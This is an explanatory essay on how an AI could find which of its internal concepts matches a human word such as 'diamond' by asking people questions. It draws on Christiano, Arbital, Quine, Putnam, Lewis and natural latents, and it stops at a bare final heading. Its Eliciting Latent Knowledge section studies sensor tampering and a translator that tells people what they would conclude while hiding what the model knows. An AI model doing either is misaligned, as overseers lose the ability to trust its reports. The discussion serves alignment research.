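# Asking Humans Questions to Find Out Which AI Concept Matches a Human Concept

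## Two world models and the mapping between them

People instruct AI systems in human words such as "diamond", "person" or "safe", but a system that has learned about the world from data sorts situations into its own categories. Several of those categories may fit everything people have said about a word and still differ on cases nobody has mentioned. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed that the AI find the cases where these categories differ and ask people about them to learn which category the word stands for.

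In the fable as *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) tells it, researchers train a neural network to pick out photographs of woods with a tank hidden in them. The network does very well, even on photographs held back from training, but then does badly on new ones. The researchers had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. In other versions, the tanks were photographed in sunshine, or the network has to tell Soviet tanks from American ones.

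The tank story is almost certainly untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces it back to 1992 through contradictory versions and suggests that it probably began with a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. In an email reproduced in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalls standing up after a talk on detecting tanks and remarking that one picture was obviously sunny and the other cloudy. A popular modern substitute is a classifier for which "wolf" meant snow in the background. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the failures of AI, but the people who built the classifier trained it badly on purpose, to see whether users would notice. Still, the logical point doesn't need a true story. If every tank in the training set comes with clouds, nothing in the labels favours tanks over clouds.

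A person who looked through the photographs might notice this ambiguity and ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" The question comes from *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment problems. If the question were hard to put into words, the person could produce new pictures, such as a tank in sunshine, and ask about those. The page also explains why the more familiar kind of machine query would not work. Suppose the network has settled on brightness and queries the user to locate the exact boundary. It shows the user random fields of pixels at middling brightness. The user, who doesn't know what the queries are for, answers "not a tank" each time, and the network learns that only quite dark pictures count. Its many queries have made the wrong concept more precise. To do better, it would have needed a second hypothesis about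 what the labels meant.

### Christiano's setup

A world model is an agent's internal representation of what exists, how it behaves and what observations it produces. An internal concept is a category, variable or direction in the AI's world model that the AI uses to sort situations, and it need not have a name. Google DeepMind (2025) describes how vision models map each image to a point in a high-dimensional space, where two images of sheep are close together and images of a sheep and a cake are far apart. A region or direction in such a space can serve as a concept.

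Two parties can watch the same events and still have different world models. In an example from Rane and colleagues, a young child sees someone pour juice from a short, stout glass into a tall, thin one and believes that the tall glass now holds more. An adult has a concept of volume that the child lacks, so the two may have trouble agreeing on a fair share of juice. Translating a statement from one party's model to the other's requires a mapping, a rule that converts states of one model into states of the other. Between an AI and a human, the mapping matches the AI's internal concepts to human ones.

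Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, put this into symbols in 2021. The human's world model has four parts:

- S, the set of possible histories of the world, each a sequence of events;
- P, a probability distribution over those histories, which covers both how things are likely to start out and how they are likely to develop;
- Ω, the set of possible observations, for example all the videos a camera could record;
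- O, a function from S to Ω that gives the observation each history would produce.

A function called Answer then takes a question and a probability distribution over S and returns a reply in ordinary language. Its reply to "Is there a cat in the room?" might be that a cat was there until recently but has probably left.

The AI has a model of the same shape, with its own S′, P′ and O′. Only Ω is common to both. Nothing in S′ has to look like a room or a cat. The intended mapping c runs from S′ to S, and under it the human's words pick out what the human meant by them. When a question q comes in along with a video ω, the AI should work out which of its own histories could have produced the video and how likely each one is, carry the result through c into human terms, and apply Answer there:

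IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

In Christiano's example, a human thinks in rigid objects and an AI thinks in small parts, which can shift continuously between being separate and belonging to a whole. The question "How many objects are in the bag?" has no direct answer in S′, because S′ contains only parts. The mapping has to group the parts first, and there is more than one way to do so. One rule could join parts that touch, and another could join parts that move together. Both rules give a count of three for three marbles lying well apart, but the touching rule gives a count of one when the marbles are pushed up against each other.

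The mapping also loses information. If the AI models bacteria and the human doesn't, c will turn a detailed account of an infection into "Alice is sick", and the course of the illness will look random. Christiano worried at first that this made even a correct mapping unsafe. An AI might carry out a plan using tiny machines that have no counterpart in S, and the honest answer to "are we in control?" would still be yes. He later tentatively concluded that the loss was tolerable, because events people can't understand only do harm through consequences they can understand. He worried more that training might never produce c. Instead of a direct translator, which reports what the AI's model represents as true, training might produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

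### Whether there is anything to translate into

Christiano assumes that an intended mapping exists. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine challenged this kind of assumption by imagining a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean rabbit, undetached rabbit part, or a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, and nothing in the speaker's behaviour would show which. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from this worry and ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts can be translated into another agent's, whatever those are.

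Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions about a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the link between the two with a latent variable, a feature of the world that the agent infers rather than observes directly. X₁ and X₂ must be independent once the value of the latent is known, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. A second condition, redundancy, requires that X₁ alone be enough to determine the latent, and that X₂ alone be enough as well. A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent because it can be determined from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and someone who knows it learns nothing about one chunk by inspecting another.

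The theorem is that a natural latent is a function of any mediating latent the other agent might use. Everything X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through the other agent's latent, because that latent accounts for all of their dependence. They share the temperature, so it must be recoverable from that latent. The converse also holds, because the other agent is allowed to use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent, so a concept that is guaranteed to be translatable must be recoverable from each of them alone. Both results are robust to small errors in the conditions.

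If the human is the agent with the natural latent, this guarantees that c exists for that concept. It doesn't identify which of the AI's many functions is the one people call temperature. Natural latents also don't always exist, and it is far from obvious that "safe" or "person" behaves like the temperature of a gas in this respect.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do unless they had narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Neural networks also seem to contain a good deal of structure that people can recognise, and different networks converge on similar representations. If that pattern holds, an AI looking for what people mean by a word may have a fairly short list to choose from. But sometimes nothing on the list will be quite right. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues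 (2026) study what happens when the human vocabulary lacks a concept that the machine's representation contains. The missing concept can create relations among the familiar concepts that can't be made consistent, however those concepts are arranged. They detected this in models trained on real language and vision tasks, and resolved it by adding the missing concept to the human set, which more questions about the old words could not have done.

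### Finding the goal again when the model changes

An AI can't pursue a goal stated in human concepts until something locates those concepts in the AI's world model. The standard thought experiment is the diamond maximizer, a program with unlimited computing power that is meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes it at length, using "ontology" to mean the set of things a world model is built from. Diamond is a good test because its definition looks precise and it raises no delicate questions of value. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

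Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and that the AI's model of the world is a collection of tokens. A carbon atom is a token of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can then write the goal by hand as the number of type-6 tokens whose list contains exactly four type-6 tokens. Later the AI finds a better model of physics, which contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 tokens. Common sense suggests that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers had been calling carbon, but the goal as written doesn't include that step. According to Soares, the AI would probably become indifferent between all outcomes in the world it believes in, and its actions would depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere.

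Arbital extends this idea to an AI whose hypotheses can only describe universes made of classical atoms. The AI's best explanation of quantum experiments will be that an enormous computer, made of atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the AI's camera. The AI will then try to make diamonds in the universe it believes exists outside the computer.

The problem should arise well before an agent discovers new physics. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, thinking of wings when it designs an aeroplane and of atoms when it does chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, the concept could move to a different place in the model even though the agent had learned nothing new about the world. So c has to be found at the outset and then found again, perhaps often.

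In comments on the Arbital page, Christiano wrote that the diamond example is misleading because it tempts people to pick out diamonds by hand inside a fixed model, which he said everyone agrees is a dead end. He argued that a system that had learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. This seems right about hand-written goals, and hardly anyone would now build an AI that way. But the system could still learn the wrong concept, as in the story of the classifier that learned to detect clouds instead of tanks. Whatever procedure finds the concept again after the model changes will also have a limited number of examples to learn from.

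### How asking people entered the picture

The earliest technical treatment, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), maps between two models held by the same agent, with no human model. The agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state of its old model O₀, and has just adopted a new model O₁. De Blanc constructs a map φ from the new states to the old ones and scores each new state by U(φ(state)). Like Christiano's c, φ maps from the agent's better model back to the one in which somebody wrote the goal. The map is probabilistic, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another.

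De Blanc chooses φ using only the structure of the two models. He looks for φ and a reverse map that let each model reproduce the other's predictions. For example, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, the outcome should match what the new model predicts directly. The models should also predict the same observations for corresponding states. A hill-climbing program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

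He tried it on an agent whose model is a corridor with four places and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The corridor turns out to have five places. The program got stuck in several different solutions, but the best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the agent's goal is still to stand on the far right, as one would hope. The new middle place had no good counterpart, and φ split it almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two middle places of the old corridor. This did no harm because the goal was at the end. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the new middle would have scored about one half. Comparing the two models could not have shown whether it should score one or zero, so someone would have had to ask.

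Four years later, Soares added the idea of asking humans questions. He was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment. He imagined a system trained on examples of happy people, rated high, and suffering people, rated low. The simplest generalization might be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, in which case cheap animatronic figures would also count as valuable. He argued that a safe learner has to notice which dimensions its training data doesn't cover and ask its operators about them. But he saw that such a system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and only ask whether brains are necessary long after the programmers had lost interest.

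Arbital states the proposal most precisely. A search for "diamond" in the AI's model may turn up several matches, and Arbital advises the AI to query the programmers when this happens, especially where the matches would lead to different strategies. It advises against treating the matches like any other uncertainty, by giving each a probability and maximizing the weighted sum. Suppose the AI puts 60 per cent on match A and 40 per cent on match B, and each unit of material can go towards only one of them. The weighted sum is highest when all the material goes to A. If people meant B, they get none of what they wanted, even though one question might have settled the matter.

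According to the same page, the AI's concept of "programmer" is part of the same world model as its other concepts, so if the AI's model of physics changes, it may be unable to find the people it is supposed to ask.

A commenter on Arbital's other page, the one with the tanks, objected that a moderately capable reasoner could easily predict what a person would say about a disputed picture, so the open question is whether the system is motivated to care, not whether it is good enough at induction. The reply was that a designer who is using induction to teach the system what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot assume that this has already worked. The objection is stronger now, because language models can predict much of what people would say. But accurate predictions are useful only if one thinks to make them about the right cases.

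In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed "inductive ambiguity identification" first among eight problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's agenda for machine learning research. They wanted a classifier that would recognise that its training set contained no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask for clarification, "querying the user only when necessary". They connected this to existing work in which a learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data. In one such scheme, KWIK ("knows what it knows"), the learner classifies a case only if all its surviving hypotheses agree, and otherwise passes the case to a human. If one hypothesis sorted pictures by tank type and another by brightness, they would disagree about a bright picture of an American tank, so it would go to the human. The guarantees assume that the initial set contains a correct hypothesis,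 and efficient algorithms existed only for simple families of hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues thought significant work remained before any of this could be used in a highly capable system.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem at the company Aligned AI, approached it through changes in the world model. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses "model splintering" to mean that the features defining a goal stop occurring together, and "concept extrapolation" to mean extending the concept to the new situation. In his example, pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" written on them, and pictures of unsmiling people have the word "sad". Once the AI can alter the text, the face and the word no longer go together, and the AI should produce more than one candidate for what its reward was about. Armstrong adds that an old concept may have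 one successor or several. "Temperature" now has at least two, the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy and the feeling that today is hot. He is also less averse than Arbital to mixing candidates. For instance, adding up the logarithms of their values would keep any single candidate from dominating. He offers this as a placeholder and concedes that it fails when one candidate rewards the opposite of what another rewards.

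By then the argument had spread beyond the researchers who founded the alignment field. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analysed a learner that infers people's values from their behaviour, and showed that it can get those values systematically wrong if it ignores differences in concepts. The 2024 paper by Rane and colleagues draws on philosophy and cognitive science to argue more broadly that humans and AI systems must align their concepts before they can even attempt to align values. That ordering may be too strict, since the 2023 paper's remedy is to infer a person's concepts and values jointly, and its experiments found that human observers do something similar when they interpret each other. Even so, aligning values does depend on aligning concepts. An AI that has learned exactly how much people value the safety of persons,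 but has the wrong category for "person", will protect the wrong things.

### Who asks whom

Either people or the AI can ask the questions. People can ask the AI whether there is a diamond in the box, or examine its internal representations for something that looks like "diamond". Most work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, involves people investigating the AI in this way. But the AI's answers depend on how it already maps human concepts to its own. An honest AI that maps "diamond" to "glittering thing" will report a diamond when it sees cut glass. Examining its representations helps, though Rane and colleagues caution that a network whose representations resemble human concepts may not use those concepts as humans do.

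When the AI asks people questions, their answers are evidence about the mapping. If a person is shown the cut glass and says "no", the AI can rule out "glittering thing". Soares, Arbital, and Taylor and colleagues had this direction of questioning in mind. Unlike answering questions, asking them requires the AI to hold at least two candidate concepts and know a case on which they differ.

In everyday collaboration people mix the two directions freely. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) give the example of a client who asks a designer to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The designer thinks of bright colours and cartoons, but the client had in mind fewer words and bolder shapes. The client can ask what the designer took "appealing" to mean, or the designer can show two alternatives and let the client choose. Subramonyam and colleagues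 want software to support both moves, but they say that the interpretation an AI displays need not faithfully expose the model's internal state. This hardly matters to someone who just wants a better poster, but it matters a good deal if the aim is to learn which internal concept the AI will act on. The two alternatives then have to come from the candidates in the AI's world model, because a plausible pair of sketches made up for the occasion would not show which concept that is.

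## When more than one mapping fits the evidence

Before an AI can offer a person two alternatives that tell its candidate concepts apart, it has to work out what each candidate implies the person will say. Christiano's formula gives the prediction: carry the AI's beliefs through a mapping into human terms, then apply Answer. Write A(c, q) for the reply that mapping c predicts to question q, and let D be the record of questions people have answered, each paired with its reply. Two mappings c₁ and c₂ are ambiguous relative to D if both predict every reply in it:

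A(c₁, q) = A(c₂, q) = a for every pair (q, a) in D

They are separable relative to a set Q of possible questions if at least one question in Q gets different predictions:

A(c₁, q) ≠ A(c₂, q) for some q in Q

The two rules for counting objects in a bag, one joining parts that touch and the other joining parts that move together, are ambiguous relative to any number of counts of scattered marbles. They are separable if Q includes a question about touching marbles, but inseparable if Q covers only scattered ones, no matter how many questions are asked. These definitions assume that a person always answers a given question the same way. If people sometimes make mistakes, each mapping assigns a probability to each possible answer, and an answer shifts the odds between mappings without ruling either out.

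Two mappings can be ambiguous for four different reasons:

- Nobody has asked yet. One question about marbles pressed together would eliminate one of the two counting rules.
- People can't answer the questions that would separate them. The mappings may differ only over a diamond that a thief has swapped for a perfect copy, or over a video that someone has faked.
- No question separates them. The mappings predict the same reply to everything anyone could ask, and differ only in the internal concepts they use to get there.
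- There is no fact about what the person meant. In 1763 nobody knew that "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Asking a jeweller of the time which one the word stood for would have been asking for a decision, because the jeweller had no earlier intention to report.

The AI can work out on its own whether two of its mappings ever predict different replies. But it needs to know a lot about people to tell whether anyone could answer the question, or whether they had a settled meaning in mind.

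### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem with goals instead of words. A learner watches an agent act and tries to infer its reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the environment. In general, infinitely many reward functions fit an agent's behavior in one environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguity that new experiments can remove from the ambiguity that no experiment can remove.

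Amin and Singh call the permanent part representational. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change how the agent should behave in any environment. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) express the same preferences in different units. Amin and Singh therefore rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1, and prove that two functions lead to the same behaviour in all environments exactly when their rescaled versions match.

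They call the removable part of this ambiguity experimental. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or a square y on the way may also give a small reward. The agent's route fits both explanations. If the experimenter moves the walls and the agent now goes to y, y must be rewarding. In another maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four steps away, which helps determine how rewarding y is compared with x.

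If the experimenter can build any environment over a set of d states, the number of experiments needed to find every reward to within ε grows only as log(d/ε). The experimenter first runs a knockout tournament, pairing up the states and letting the agent choose whether to stay in one state or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates, so with 100 states, seven rounds find the best state and seven more find the worst. Then, for every other state, the agent chooses between that state for certain and a gamble between the worst and the best. Each choice halves the range in which the state's reward can lie, so seven rounds determine all the rewards to within a hundredth of the full range, for a total of 21 experiments.

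That number is so small partly because one experiment reveals what the agent would do in every state at once. A person answering questions gives one reply at a time, so the same procedure would take nearly nine hundred replies. Amin and Singh also think it unrealistic that an experimenter could design any environment they wanted. With a limited stock of environments, any ambiguity that remains after trying them all cannot be removed. They prove that the simple strategy of always picking the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most surviving reward functions does nearly as well as possible in this setting. Using a variety of environments matters a great deal. In simulated mazes where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1, the best method restricted to a single maze still had an error above 5.

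An AI needs a variety of tasks to learn a person's goal, even when the person is helping. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) discusses a scheme in which a person and an AI act together, so that the person can actively reduce the AI's uncertainty about the goal. If they share only one task, several reward functions can still fit everything the person does.

No experiment can rule out that an agent is indifferent to every outcome. If every state has the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, including behaviour that looks purposeful. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents would misjudge others that had goals, so Amin and Singh let their algorithm return any answer when the agent is indifferent. A person with no settled meaning for a concept presents a similar difficulty, because they will usually answer yes or no if pressed, and some mapping will always fit the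 answer.

Differences of scale are harmless because they don't change what the agent would do in any situation. Two mappings that agree on every question people can answer might still lead an AI that acts on them to do different things, so this agreement isn't enough to show that the choice between them is harmless.

### Quine's rabbit

Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that some ambiguity would remain after every possible question. He imagined a linguist who doesn't know the speaker's language and whose only evidence is what the speaker will agree to or reject in circumstances they can both observe. For example, the linguist can wait for a rabbit to appear, say "Gavagai?" and note whether the speaker agrees.

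Besides rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages, "gavagai" could refer to the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or to rabbithood in the abstract. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at one of these also points at all the others.

Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" does not settle whether "gavagai" means a whole rabbit or a rabbit part, because the linguist has to translate "is the same as" before asking. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the linguist asks this while pointing to a rabbit's ear and its foot. A speaker who means the whole animal should say yes, since both belong to one rabbit. But the phrase translated as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case a speaker who means rabbit parts should also say yes. Both translations predict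 a no for the ears of two different rabbits. Quine claims more generally that one can keep any of the rival translations by "compensatorily juggling the translation of numerical identity and associated particles".

So far, the argument shows that the linguist can't find out which translation is right. Quine went further and argued that there is no fact about which one is right. He held that physical facts must settle any facts about meaning, and that the relevant physical facts are speakers' dispositions to agree and disagree. Because these dispositions fit several translations equally well, they don't make any one of them the correct translation. On this view, if no question can separate two mappings, there is no fact about which of them the human meant.

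Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its data, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation is less determined than science, because even choosing a complete theory of nature would leave the choice of translation open. The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted the rival translations but compared them to different temperature scales, which don't make temperature any less real. Others found Quine's conclusion impossible to believe because it implies that speakers don't know what they mean. Soames counts Quine's doctrines among the most famous in the philosophy of the past fifty years but notes that they are far from universally accepted.

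The last step seems the easiest to reject. Dispositions to answer are a small part of the physical facts about a speaker, and we would need a further argument to show that nothing else about the speaker's brain, or about how the speaker learned the word, affects what it means. The earlier steps are harder to reject, and they apply directly to an AI that can learn only from answers.

Quine thought translators could still choose a translation in practice. Understanding Society's *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes a passage saying that they follow an unspoken maxim that a short expression probably refers to something enduring and fairly uniform that moves as a whole against its background. He also thought questions could fully settle the meaning of some words. A word means "not" if it turns every short sentence a speaker accepts into one the speaker rejects, and vice versa. Similar tests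 identify "and" and "or", but not "all" or "some", because the truth of sentences with "all" or "some" depends on which objects the other words refer to.

The rabbit ambiguity also seems harmless. Suppose an AI takes "gavagai" to mean rabbit parts and adjusts its interpretation of "same" and the number words to fit. If it is told to keep ten gavagai alive, it will keep ten rabbits alive, because the adjustments that hid the difference from the questioner also stop it from changing what the AI has to do.

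### Scrambling reference

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument allows much wilder alternatives than rabbit parts. An interpretation of a language assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate, such as "is a cat". Take any rule π that shuffles the objects, sending each to exactly one other or to itself. Now reinterpret the language: a name that referred to x refers to π(x), and a predicate that applied to x applies to π(x). Then

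"n is F" is true under the new interpretation exactly when it was true under the old one

because both the object and the set have moved together. The same trick works for relations such as "is on", and therefore for longer sentences built from these pieces. If π swaps a cat named Tibbles with a cherry, "Tibbles" now names the cherry and "cat" applies to it, so "Tibbles is a cat" stays true. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* notes that Putnam didn't himself accept that reference is this loose. He meant the argument as a threat to metaphysical realism, the view that the world has its objects and properties independently of how anyone describes it.

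Putnam also had a version in which every sentence keeps its truth conditions as well as its truth value. In one of his examples, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in situations where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree. The references change in other situations so that "a cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same possible worlds as before. This is reassuring for an AI's purposes, because an AI that tried to make the sentence true under this interpretation would still have to bring about a world with a cat on a mat. The reinterpretation is like a change of units in Amin and Singh's sense.

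Mappings are dangerous when they are only partly scrambled. A mapping can make every recorded sentence true but be wrong in situations nobody has described. The AI can also take one word's meaning from a scrambled mapping and combine it with the ordinary meanings of other words. If "diamond" refers to eggs and "protect" still means protect, the AI will guard eggs instead of diamonds.

### A translator that makes every answer true

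LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a setting where this could happen. Engineers train a network to predict what cameras and other sensors will record, then search for actions whose predicted recordings look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The network's internal state may represent the tampering even when the recording doesn't show it, and the open problem is how to train a model to report such things.

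One approach would be to train a second network, a translator, on questions about the scene that people have already answered. In a logician's terms, the answers are a set of sentences, the first network's internal states are the available objects, and training is a search for an interpretation that makes the sentences true. Such an interpretation is easy to find, but it may not be the right one. The translator might attach "diamond" to the first network's representation of eggs and adjust other words to match. More of these scrambled interpretations are possible when the network is larger relative to the number of answers.

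More answers should help rule out wrong mappings. Few things have exactly the same structure, so a mapping that treats eggs as diamonds should eventually predict a wrong reply. But further answers from the same people would never expose a translator that works out what they would say and then constructs an interpretation of the network's states that makes it true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. Such a translator isn't quite a human simulator, because its replies are true of the network's states under the interpretation it constructed, but it is no more useful than one.

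Human mistakes make the problem worse. When a person gives a wrong answer, training penalises the intended mapping for disagreeing and rewards a scrambled mapping under which that answer is correct. In ordinary translation, speakers of both languages can object to a bad translation, but here all the corrections come from the humans.

The argument is much weaker against a mapping that has to stay fixed from one question to the next. If a scramble is fixed in advance and its predictions are no better than coin tosses, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting twenty fresh yes-or-no questions all right. But there are far more than a million mappings to start with. Suppose an AI's world model distinguishes 30 kinds of object and "diamond" could stand for any collection of them. That gives 2³⁰ candidates, or about a billion. Correct answers about 20 of the kinds leave 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and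 exactly half of these include any given kind that nobody asked about. So unless there is some reason to prefer certain collections over others, we can't tell from the answers whether "diamond" includes any of the remaining kinds.

### Naturalness and history

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that some collections of things are more eligible than others to be what a word refers to. For example, suppose "grue" describes things that are green up to a certain date and blue afterwards. Before that date, everything people have said about "green" fits grue equally well. Lewis answered that "green" refers to the more natural property, because green things are all of a kind and grue things aren't. For the same reason, "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* (1997) describes the underlying position as a belief that classes are real and that some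 are natural while others are arbitrary.

Putnam's answer to such proposals was that any new constraint on reference is just more theory, and one can reinterpret the words of that theory too, including "natural". But Lewis's constraint doesn't depend on anyone stating it. If nature has joints, they restrict what words can refer to even if nobody has a word for them. The builders of an AI are in an even better position, because they can add a penalty on complicated mappings to the training procedure. The penalty then affects which mapping training finds, regardless of how anyone interprets a description of it.

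Researchers still have to decide what counts as complicated. If "bleen" describes things that are blue up to the date and green afterwards, an AI whose basic categories were grue and bleen would have to define green in a more complicated way, as grue until the date and bleen from then on. A penalty on complexity would then count against the human concept. So the constraint helps only if the AI's basic categories are already fairly close to ours. In practice, if the correct interpretation of a network is complicated, it will also be hard to judge whether researchers have discovered structure in the network or invented it.

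Lewis didn't expect to remove every ambiguity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an earlier paper in which he said that a good grammar for a tribe's language could make "gavagai" true of either lasting rabbits or their time-slices, "and that's that". But he denied that anyone had shown that radically different interpretations could meet all the proper constraints. If somebody did produce two such interpretations, he would have concluded that philosophers hadn't yet found all the constraints.

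A concept's history can also help narrow the choice. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. Structure alone can't always show what something represents. An unlabeled model of the solar system might pass for a model of the atom, but a record of how somebody made it would show which it was. Researchers could likewise record which training data each of an AI's internal concepts formed in response to. A mapping from "diamond" to the egg concept would then look wrong, because pictures of eggs had produced that concept.

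But history can't separate things that have always occurred together. Whenever a rabbit prompted someone to say "rabbit", a stage of a rabbit was also present. In the tank story, clouds were present whenever tanks were, so a full record of training would show that both helped shape the network's concept.

### Natural latents

Lewis treated naturalness as a basic fact that needs no further explanation. The natural latents of Wentworth and Lorell could do similar work, and their definition uses only probabilities. In symbols, the two conditions on a latent Λ over observables X₁ and X₂ are:

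- Mediation (the observables are independent given Λ): P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy (each observable determines Λ): Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Put together, these require the two observables to agree about something and to be otherwise unrelated.

For example, suppose two photographs show the same wood on the same day. Let T be 1 if there is a tank and W be 1 if the weather is cloudy. The photographs also have film grain, N₁ and N₂, which is either coarse or fine. Suppose all four variables are independent coin tosses, so that X₁ = (T, W, N₁) and X₂ = (T, W, N₂). The pair Λ = (T, W) is a natural latent. It satisfies redundancy because anyone can read it off either photograph. It satisfies mediation because the photographs are independent given Λ. For instance, the chance that both show a tank, clouds and coarse grain is 1/16, four times the product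 of the separate chances, 1/8 × 1/8. Given that there is a tank and it is cloudy, the chance is 1/4, which equals the product of the separate chances, 1/2 × 1/2.

Another AI might store the same information differently, using W and a variable U that is 1 when the photograph shows a tank or clouds but not both. Neither variable means "tank", but together they determine T, which is 1 exactly when U and W differ. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that T can be recovered this way, because U and W together account for all the dependence between the two photographs.

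The theorem also shortens the list of candidates. Anything one can determine from each photograph separately must be a function of the natural latent. There are eight kinds of photograph here, and so 2⁸ = 256 ways of sorting them into "yes" and "no". Only 16 of these depend on T and W alone. If people have said yes to tanks under cloud and no to empty woods in sunshine, four of the 16 are left: tank, cloud, both together, and at least one of the two. Two more questions, about a tank in sunshine and an empty wood under cloud, would distinguish these four. Without the restriction, 16 candidates would be left, and distinguishing them would take four questions.

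The guarantee depends on the human and the AI agreeing on how likely every combination of observations is. In the tank story, T always equaled W in the training photographs. Over those photographs alone, "tank" and "cloud" are both natural latents, and by the theorem, any two natural latents over the same observables are interchangeable. They stop being interchangeable once a tank appears on a sunny day. Natural latents work well against scrambled mappings, but they cannot separate concepts that coincide in all the data.

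Real cases will satisfy the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell work out the resulting error in one example. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, then does the same again with the same coin. The two batches nearly always agree, and seeing one leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits on average. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair, for which knowing the bias barely helps predict the result. A small average error could likewise hide large disagreements about borderline diamonds or persons, which are the cases most worth asking about.

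Apart from the coin and the gas, Wentworth and Lorell's examples include a biased die and a random process in which some features persist while the rest keep changing. They didn't test any human concepts. "Diamond" looks like a reasonable fit, because any sizeable piece of a diamond has the same arrangement of carbon atoms, and the remaining details of one piece reveal little about another. "Person" is more doubtful. Sightings of the same person on Monday and Friday can also share a limp, a coat and a bad mood, so being the same person doesn't account for everything they have in common. "Safe" seems to fail the redundancy condition, because a building can have nothing wrong on nine floors and a gas leak on the tenth, and nobody could infer the leak from the other nine.

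## Finding the rival concepts that fit the same examples

A person can list by hand the four ways of sorting photographs by tanks and clouds, but a neural network trained on such photographs ends up with only one of them. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors on the labeled examples. Once one rule fits the labels, few errors remain to push the network toward another, so the system has no rival concepts to ask a person about.

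Training usually finds the simplest rule. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour alone works on everything except polar bears, while shape works almost everywhere but takes a more complicated rule. They trained networks on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a zero always next to a car and a one always next to a truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. Shuffling the digits among the test pictures cut the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling the photographs made no difference, so the networks used only the digits. On artificial data, networks relied on a simple feature that could be right at most 95 per cent of the time, even though more complicated features were always right.

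Training an ensemble, meaning several copies of a network with different random starting points, is an unreliable way to find rival concepts because every copy has the same bias towards simple rules. Shah and colleagues found that independently trained copies made the same errors and differed only when the available features were equally simple. More recently, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proved for one small mathematical problem that the standard training algorithm is biased towards a shortcut.

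### Diversify and Disambiguate

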